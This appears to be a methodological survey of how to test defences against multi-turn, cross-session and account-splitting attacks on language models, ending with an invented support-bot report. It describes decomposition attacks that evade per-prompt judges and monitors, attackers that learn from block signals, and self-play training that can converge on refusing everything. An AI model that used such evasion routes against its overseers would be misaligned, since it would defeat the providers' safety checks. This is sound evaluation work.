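Mehta, Selvanayagam and Lam (2026) report a much more optimistic result in *FragBench*. They took 24 real cyber-incident campaigns, spread each over separate sessions, and trained detectors on the pattern of each user's interactions. The detectors reached F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.96. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, and its maximum is 1.

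A judge that read one prompt at a time did little better than chance on the same data, but Mehta and colleagues had deliberately used a program to rewrite the pieces to get past that judge. They did not rewrite them to get past the user-level detectors. The pattern is clearly detectable, but an attacker who knew about the detector might be able to disguise it.

### When nothing links the accounts

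These monitors all need to know which requests belong together, but *TwinGate* (2026) assumes that the service receives only the text of each request, with no reliable session label or network address. It checks new requests against a single history of all users' traffic.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove a limit on what a monitor can learn from any such record. Suppose a harmful task needs three answers, each of which honest people also ask for, and three new accounts request one answer each. The accounts may belong to three strangers, or to one attacker who combines the answers elsewhere. Either way, the provider receives the same requests in the same order from the same accounts, so a monitor working from that record has to treat the two cases alike, even if it has extra computing power and understands each request perfectly.

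The provider can still benefit if honest people who need such answers mostly use established accounts while attackers have to open new ones. Treating new accounts strictly then stops attacks and affects few honest people. If honest people also use new accounts, they get the same strict treatment as attackers.

Sun and colleagues prove that, even in the favourable case, the attacker's chance of success approaches certainty as the number of retries grows if the provider may deny only a small, fixed share of honest requests.

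Their benchmark shows why the numbers are so unfavourable. It contains 91 tasks split into 365 pieces, about four per task, and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. A defence may block at most 1% of those harmless requests. A defence that can't tell them from the attacker's requests will also block only about 1% of the attacker's, so at least 96% of four-piece tasks get through on the first attempt. In testing, none of ten defences stopped the attacks while keeping to that limit and a 0.5% limit for unrelated traffic. On kinds of task new to the defences, the attacker succeeded at least 99% of the time with one attempt and every time with two.

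One attacker learned only from whether the service allowed or blocked each request, and it succeeded 99.4% of the time. An attacker that kept to a fixed approach succeeded 47.2% of the time. A test that hides blocks from the attacker will therefore make a cross-session defence look better than it is.

The proof applies only to tasks that split into pieces a provider would willingly answer one by one, and to accounts that leave no usable link. How many dangerous tasks meet the first condition is unclear. GPT-5 left about half of the pieces in BSD unanswered, which suggests that many tasks don't split this way, at least with the attackers tested so far. The second condition depends on how hard or expensive it is to get a new account. Brown and colleagues note that switching accounts takes effort and may itself look unusual, and that identity checks like those in banking would make switching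 harder. Sun and colleagues also list reliable identity checks and charges for new identities as ways to avoid their result. When testing any of these defences, the number of accounts and the chance of linking them may matter more than the choice of classifier.

### The earlier record with image classifiers

Stateful defences, which now protect chat services, were used on image classifiers before those services existed. An attacker who can't see a classifier's inner workings typically submits many slightly altered copies of one picture and watches how the answer changes. A defence from 2020 checked each new picture for near-copies in a window of earlier ones. Later versions made the comparison faster or reduced false alarms.

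Brown and colleagues report that OARS, an attack built to adapt to stateful defences, defeated even a version with adaptive thresholds. Feng and colleagues described OARS in a 2023 paper whose title says that stateful defences "are not yet secure".

The parallel with language models is only partial, because a program can easily measure how alike two pictures are, but the pieces of a split task need not resemble one another. A similarity check should work better against an attacker who sends hundreds of variations of one prompt. But the image defences also looked sound until researchers designed attacks to beat them, and few tests of cross-session monitors for language models have used such attacks. Brown and colleagues' diluted histories are a step towards this, although their simulated users followed a fixed mixture and didn't react to the monitor.

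### Defences that change between rounds

A repair to the defence's own rules or parameters applies to everyone, so the provider doesn't need to recognise the attacker.

In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) set a red team against a guardrail, a set of rules that screens a model's conversations. After each round, a blue team studied the successful attacks and added rules. Both teams were language-model agents that started each round afresh, so only the guardrail's rules carried over. Across four rounds, the share of attacks the guardrail stopped rose from 0% to 45%, and the average number of turns needed to breach it rose from 1.50 to 11.09. False alarms stayed rare, and the later rules also stopped more of the attacks from earlier rounds.

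The attacker still won more than half the time at the end. It was also at an unusual disadvantage because it kept nothing from earlier rounds, while the defender accumulated lessons. An attacker with a permanent library, such as MemoAttack, would have its own record to draw on. The defender could also study every successful attack, but a real provider may never find out that an attack succeeded.

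Huang and colleagues also tested the final rules on saved prompts from other benchmarks. On JailbreakBench, the final rules stopped 99% of prompts, up from 96% with the original rules. Because the original rules already stopped nearly all the prompts, this is weak evidence that the final rules generalise.

In their second experiment, on ten flaws in a web application, the blue team had fixed 90% of the flaws by the fifth round while keeping the application running. A comparison team of cooperating agents, with no opponent, stopped attacks by breaking the application in up to 60% of cases. A test that measured only whether attacks failed would have counted these cases as successful defences.

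*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used ten months of real conversations to test a jailbreak detector that was retrained every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels. Retraining cut the share of missed attacks from 4% to 0.3%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The method works because general-purpose jailbreaks change slowly, but the people in that data were not trying to beat this detector. If the detector mistook a new kind of attack for harmless text, the next round of training could reinforce the mistake. The paper adds a separate method for spotting new attacks.

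Self-play training changes the model itself. In Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam method, one model plays both attacker and defender and learns from the results. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that sharing parameters weakens the attacker. When the defender resists a prompt, the update that reinforces the safe reply also makes the shared model less likely to write that prompt. When an attack succeeds, one part of the update reinforces the attack and another suppresses the weakness it exposed. The model can then avoid the contest instead of finding stronger attacks.

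Their alternative, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), freezes the shared model and trains a separate small adapter for each role. The table shows how often attacks from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, succeeded against three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Model size | No extra training | Self-RedTeam | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 94.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| 7 billion | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
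| 14 billion | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Separating the roles produced better attackers. Against the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, the ABS attacker succeeded on 24 of 100 requests and the Self-RedTeam attacker on 9. But the two methods' defenders of that size did about equally well on WildJailbreak, so training against a stronger attacker doesn't guarantee a stronger defender. When La Malfa and colleagues set the two methods against each other, the ABS attackers won 17% to 18% of the time and the Self-RedTeam attackers 6%. Both the attacker and the defender differed between those matches, so the results can't show which one caused the gap.

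La Malfa and colleagues also prove that a stable outcome of this training game can be a model that refuses everything. A stable outcome therefore guarantees safe replies within the game but not useful ones, so a tester still has to check how the model responds to harmless requests.

Training the attacker and defender as entirely separate models brings another problem, which Tava (2026) measured in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. Over 12 rounds, the attacker's attempts at the same goal grew more alike, and the average distance between them, as measured by a text-comparison model, fell to about 62% of its starting value. Meanwhile, the attacker's first-try success against a frozen copy of the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

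The attacker also improved faster than the defender that was learning from it. Its success rate in training rose from about 4% in the first few updates to about 40% in the last few. The defender was losing to fewer and fewer kinds of attack, and had less and less chance to practise against others. Tava ran the experiment only three times, with small models, and decided when to stop after seeing the diversity figures, so the exact size of the narrowing is uncertain. But a developer who tests a defender only against the attacker it trained with could easily miss the attacks that the attacker has stopped trying.

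Neither RvB nor the self-play experiments split a task among sessions or accounts, and La Malfa and colleagues leave attacks assembled from many pieces to future work. The RvB and ABS experiments also didn't test the finished defence against a new attacker with a large budget and a lasting record of its failures. Nasr and colleagues used this kind of test to break defences with reported attack success rates near zero. RvB's 45% block rate was measured only against an attacker that had to start again every round.

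## Designing, running and reporting the test

A tester can correct some mistakes after a test by rescoring the saved conversations, but not mistakes in the memory rules, the attacker's instructions or the feedback it receives. These three change what the attacker writes from the second round onwards, so the tester has to settle them before the first battle.

### Before the first battle

The plan should start by describing the deployment, including which product is being attacked, who attacks it and what that person wants. A plan that names only a model is too vague. For the shop's support bot, the plan would say that a customer types into a chat window, can open a new chat at any time, can't edit the conversation, and wants a discount code despite not having had a late parcel. One way to check the plan is to ask two colleagues what test they would build from it. If their tests let the defender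 remember different things, the plan needs more detail.

Next, the tester writes down what each side keeps within a battle and between battles. Notes that carry over from one battle to the next are easy to overlook. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a platform where one team's attacker plays against another team's defence, with a shared target model behind it. The platform can look up strategies that worked in past sessions, so an attacker could start a new battle with lessons from old ones. To prevent this, Shen and colleagues cleared the attacker's strategy memory before each pairing and let it learn only within that pairing's thirty rounds. However, they ran the battles for one of their four target models with the attacker in a different state, so comparing that model with the others also compares two attacker states.

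If the tester runs the battles in random order, the first-round success rate should rise over the course of the test if memory leaks from one battle to the next, and stay level if every battle starts clean.

The attacker's instructions must describe the defender it will face, since attackers that wrongly expected a continuing conversation did very badly in one of Jain's experiments. Each memory condition therefore needs its own instructions, and the tester should spend equal effort improving each set on practice tasks. The tester can spot a mismatch in the transcripts when the attacker refers to messages the defender never received.

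The budget should count every message the target model answers, including retries and exchanges that the attacker later deletes. *AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026), for example, allows seven turns with up to three retries each, so the target can answer far more messages than the final conversation contains. Zhang and colleagues also limit the number of strategies an attacker may sample. The target's request log is the best check on the count. Every battle the attacker lost should have used the full budget, and the comparison is unfair if lost battles used more requests in one condition than in another.

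The last decision before the test is what the attacker learns from a failure. Jain and colleagues gave their attacker the defender's replies and the value that the success check had extracted from them. The supplier with the doctored invoice would get neither. For a realistic success rate, the attacker should see only what its real counterpart would see, and a separate judge should decide the final result. If that is impractical, the tester can run some of the battles both with and without the extra feedback. A large difference in success rates would mean that the main result depends on information no real attacker has.

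### Running the four cells

All four combinations of attacker and defender memory should use the same tasks, in mixed order and over the same few days. Otherwise, a difference between combinations could come from harder tasks or a model update. The tester also needs to log the model version with every request. Shen and colleagues didn't record which models were the targets, so they had to work this out later by matching request times in another log. For two of the four targets, they had only one match. They don't name the judge model, because no run file recorded it.

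The earlier experiments did not test an attacker without memory against a defender that keeps the conversation. In this test, the attacker writes each message from the task description alone, while the test program adds every message and reply to one continuing chat with the defender.

Round one is a check on the whole grid, because neither side has anything to remember yet and the cells differ only in the attacker's instructions. If the cells' first-round success rates differ by more than chance would explain, something other than memory is affecting the results.

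The attacker also needs an opponent it can beat. Shen and colleagues paired the same weak defence with several target models. The attacker won none of 30 rounds against one target and 21 of 30 against another, so the zero reflected the target's own caution, not a strong defence. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) recommends measuring the attack's success rate on a model known to have the weakness and on one known to be acceptable. Suppose an attack beats unsafe models 90% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time. A failed attack is then nine times as likely against a safe model as against an unsafe one. If the attack beats safe models 85% of the time, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely, which makes it weak evidence of which kind of model the tester has.

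### Counting the wins

The test program should save the round in which each win occurred. The tester can then report the success rate at several cutoffs, such as 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 rounds, without running new battles. Choosing the cutoffs in advance prevents the tester from picking the one that looks best.

However, a saved battle can't show what would have happened after it stopped. Thirteen of Jain's 945 battles ended early because of events that the final success check doesn't count as wins. If the attacker had gone on to win all of them, the total number of wins would have been 121 instead of 108. When the check used during the battle is uncertain, it is safer to let the battle use its full budget.

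The choice of success check can matter more than this. The table shows the number of wins in 315 battles against each defender, as counted by Jain and colleagues' main check and by their broader search of the whole output.

| Success check | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario-specific | 25 | 30 | 53 | 108 |
| Whole output | 48 | 34 | 70 | 152 |

Opus has the fewest losses under the main check, but GPT-5.4 has the fewest under the broader one. The totals fall to 97 and 141 without the battles in which the defender seems to have approved code that the attacker had already repaired. Checks can also miss leaks. In one scenario, the checking program ignored text that looked like part of a refusal, but one of the words it used to recognise refusals also appeared in the protected email address. Testers should publish the count under each reasonable check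 and read the transcripts on which the checks disagree.

Crashes can distort the count even more. Jain and colleagues also held a competition in which teams submitted attackers and defences built on the same small open model. The defence's software failed in 838 of 18,422 battles, and the original labels counted each failure as an attacker win. One team's defence crashed in about half its battles. It had the worst result in the contest when crashes counted as losses, with attackers winning 53% of the time, and the best when crashed battles were left out, with attackers winning 5.7%.

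Neither figure describes that defence well, because a crashed support bot reveals no code but doesn't help customers either. *PACE* (2026) reports technical failures as a separate rate and leaves results out of its main table when more than 5% of their runs failed. Error messages or empty replies among the recorded wins are a sign that the scoring program has made this mistake.

A defence can also get credit for the target model's own refusals. In a 30-round run, Shen and colleagues measured a defence rate of 1.000 for a deliberately minimal filter, meaning the attacker obtained nothing in any round. But the filter blocked nothing, and the target refused all 30 attacks on its own. The attributed defence rate, which counts only rounds in which the defence blocked or changed something, was 0.000. A second run with another target gave the same result. To catch this, the tester should record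 which component ended each round and run some battles with the defence switched off.

If a language model judges the attacks, its mistakes may differ between conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured success rate as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. The same could happen between memory conditions, since a model that has its earlier refusals in its context may word its replies differently. People should therefore check a sample of verdicts from every cell.

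### Adding honest users

Testers should also send harmless conversations through the same system and report how many finish without a wrongful block, as Pfister and colleagues do with their session completion rate. The harmless conversations should resemble the attacks in subject and length, because a support bot that answers questions about opening hours may still turn away a customer whose parcel really was late.

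A test with few honest users gives only a rough estimate of how much a defence reduces helpfulness. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph of defensive instructions and checked whether it made the models less helpful. A judge rated 22 of 30 replies helpful without the paragraph and 23 of 30 with it, but with so few replies, the true change could be about 20 percentage points in either direction. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which tests a defence against multi-turn attacks, reports wrongful refusals on larger sets of 250 and 340 prompts and gives a confidence interval for each.

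Retries can also hide how often a defence refuses harmless requests. In Jain's competition, one team's defence passed 70.8% of harmless topics on the first attempt and 89.6% when allowed up to three attempts. A real customer might leave after the first refusal, so the report should give the first-attempt rate first.

### How many battles the test needs

Suppose the tester wants to distinguish a 10% success rate from a 5% one. By convention, the test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power) and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. If battles are independent, the number needed in each condition is roughly

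n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and 7.85 follows from the chosen power and false-alarm rate. This gives 432 battles, and a slightly more exact formula gives 435. Rarer events need far more. To distinguish 1% from 0.5%, Kaur calculates that each condition needs about 4,670 trials.

These formulas give the number of battles, not messages. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. *Cortex* (2026) likewise treats an adaptive attack with several passes as a single trial with its own fixed budget.

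In ACEA, three 30-round runs of the same pairing gave success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%, an average of 13.3%. If each round had an independent 13.3% chance of success, only about one run in 70 would contain no successes. Rounds within a run probably succeed or fail together, so three such runs provide much less information than 90 independent trials.

Repeating battles on a few scenarios causes a similar problem. Jain's main experiment had 45 battles in each of 21 scenarios, and the outcome depended heavily on the scenario, with attackers winning between 0 and 30 battles in each. These counts imply a correlation of about 0.25 between battles in the same scenario. With m = 45 and ρ = 0.25, the formula 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which also applies to attackers with a shared library, gives a variance about 12 times as large as for independent battles. The 945 battles therefore predict the success rate on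 new scenarios only about as precisely as 80 independent ones would, and the 95% confidence interval widens from 9.6–13.6% to roughly 4–18%.

More repetition can't solve this, because 21 scenarios with a correlation of 0.25 can never give more information than 84 independent battles. That limit is the number of scenarios divided by the correlation. The table shows what each condition would need to match 435 independent battles at the same correlation.

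| Battles per task | Total battles | Different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 435 | 435 |
| 3 | about 650 | about 218 |
| 5 | 870 | 174 |
| 20 | about 2,500 | about 125 |

The correlation differs between test suites, so a pilot run should be used to estimate it. Comparisons between cells may need fewer battles than the table suggests, because using the same tasks in every cell cancels out much of the difference in difficulty. This helps less when the effect of memory varies between tasks. In Jain's experiment on defender memory, one of three scenarios accounted for most of the effect, and running hundreds more battles on the same three wouldn't show how common scenarios like that one are.

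The unit of analysis should therefore be the task, not the individual battle. *PACE* resamples whole tasks when several attacks share one, and plans to compare defences on identical cases. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, ran each configuration three times. This gave about 252 runs per model and condition, enough to detect differences as small as 10 to 13 percentage points. As a simple check that any tester could copy, it repeated the analysis with one random run per configuration, and 13 of its 16 significant comparisons remained significant.

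Someone who cares only about a fixed set of scenarios can use the narrower interval. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance on a wider population of similar ones, according to Executive Gov. Red teams should also state whether their results describe a fixed set of scenarios or a wider population of similar ones.

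When the attacker never wins, the report still needs an upper limit on the true success rate. For n independent battles, that limit is about 3/n at 95% confidence. Kaur gives the example of 520 trials without a failure, where the limit is 0.57%.

### What the report should contain

Ulurmak and Kurban ask testers of multi-turn attacks to state the maximum number of turns, whether the attacker sees hidden policy signals, whether the conversation resets between trials, and whether a single harmful reply counts as success. They want testers to set attempt budgets in advance and report both per-attempt and cumulative rates at each budget. For defences, they ask for one table combining attack results with usefulness, wrongful refusals, judge validation, added delay and compute used.

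Most of these recommendations fit the procedure above. Reporting delay and compute use is a useful addition, since a monitor that rereads the whole conversation has more to process at every turn. But the recommendations list conversation history as one kind of attacker access and don't cover what the attacker remembers from other sessions. Two tests could therefore have the same answers to every recommended question even though only one attacker kept notes across sessions. In Jain's history control, the attackers without a history never won. A report on a multi-round test should therefore also describe the attacker's memory within and between battles, and whether the attacker's instructions matched the defender's real state. It should also give the crash rate and identify which component stopped each attack.

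Kaur adds the more basic requirement that reports give exact counts of trials and successes in the same unit. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. But the testers sampled five responses per prompt, so readers can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful. Across nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one measure reported with both an exact count of harmful results and an exact total.

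### A model report for a support bot

The shop, its bot and all the figures below are invented. The intervals are at the 95% level.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deployment | Support bot in a website chat window, without login; one fixed model version and set of instructions, tested over five days |
| Attacker's goal | Get a discount code without having had a late parcel |
| Attacker's memory | Its messages, the bot's replies and its own notes, or nothing; cleared after every battle |
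| Bot's memory | A new chat each round, or one continuing chat; no notes between chats |
| Attacker's instructions | A separate, accurate version for each cell |
| Feedback | Only the text a customer would see |
| Budget | 10 messages answered by the bot per battle, including retries |
| Tasks | 240 customer stories, each used twice in every cell |
| Success check | A program looks for the code, including altered forms; two people read every win and 200 losses |
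| Crashes | 11 of 1,931 battles (0.6%), reported separately and run again |
| Attack check | The attacker with notes won 55 of 60 battles against a weaker model with the same instructions |

The shares of battles won within ten messages were:

| | New chat each round | One continuing chat |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker keeps notes** | 72/480, 15.0% (12.0–18.7%) | 43/480, 9.0% (6.6–12.0%) |
| **Attacker has no notes** | 24/480, 5.0% (3.3–7.5%) | 19/480, 4.0% (2.5–6.2%) |

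Results for the same story had a correlation of 0.1, so the 480 battles in each cell count as about 436 independent ones, and the intervals allow for this. In round one, the attacker won between 3 and 5 battles in every cell, so there is no sign that the instructions alone caused the differences. With notes and new chats, the attacker's success rate rose from 0.8% after one message to 6.0% after three and 15.0% after ten.

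Keeping the chat open lowered the success rate of an attacker with notes by 6.0 percentage points (1.8 to 10.3). But customers can open a new chat whenever they like, so the shop should plan around the 15.0% rate. An attacker that switches between old and new chats might succeed more often. The shop's filter blocked 31 of the bot's replies, and in the other failed rounds the model itself withheld the code.

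Of 500 honest customers, 470 (94.0%, interval 91.6–95.8%) finished without a wrongful refusal. Among the 100 who had a late parcel but had lost the confirmation email, 84 (84.0%, interval 75.6–89.9%) did.

The result does not cover attacks that continue over several days, during which staff might read the logs and change the bot's instructions.
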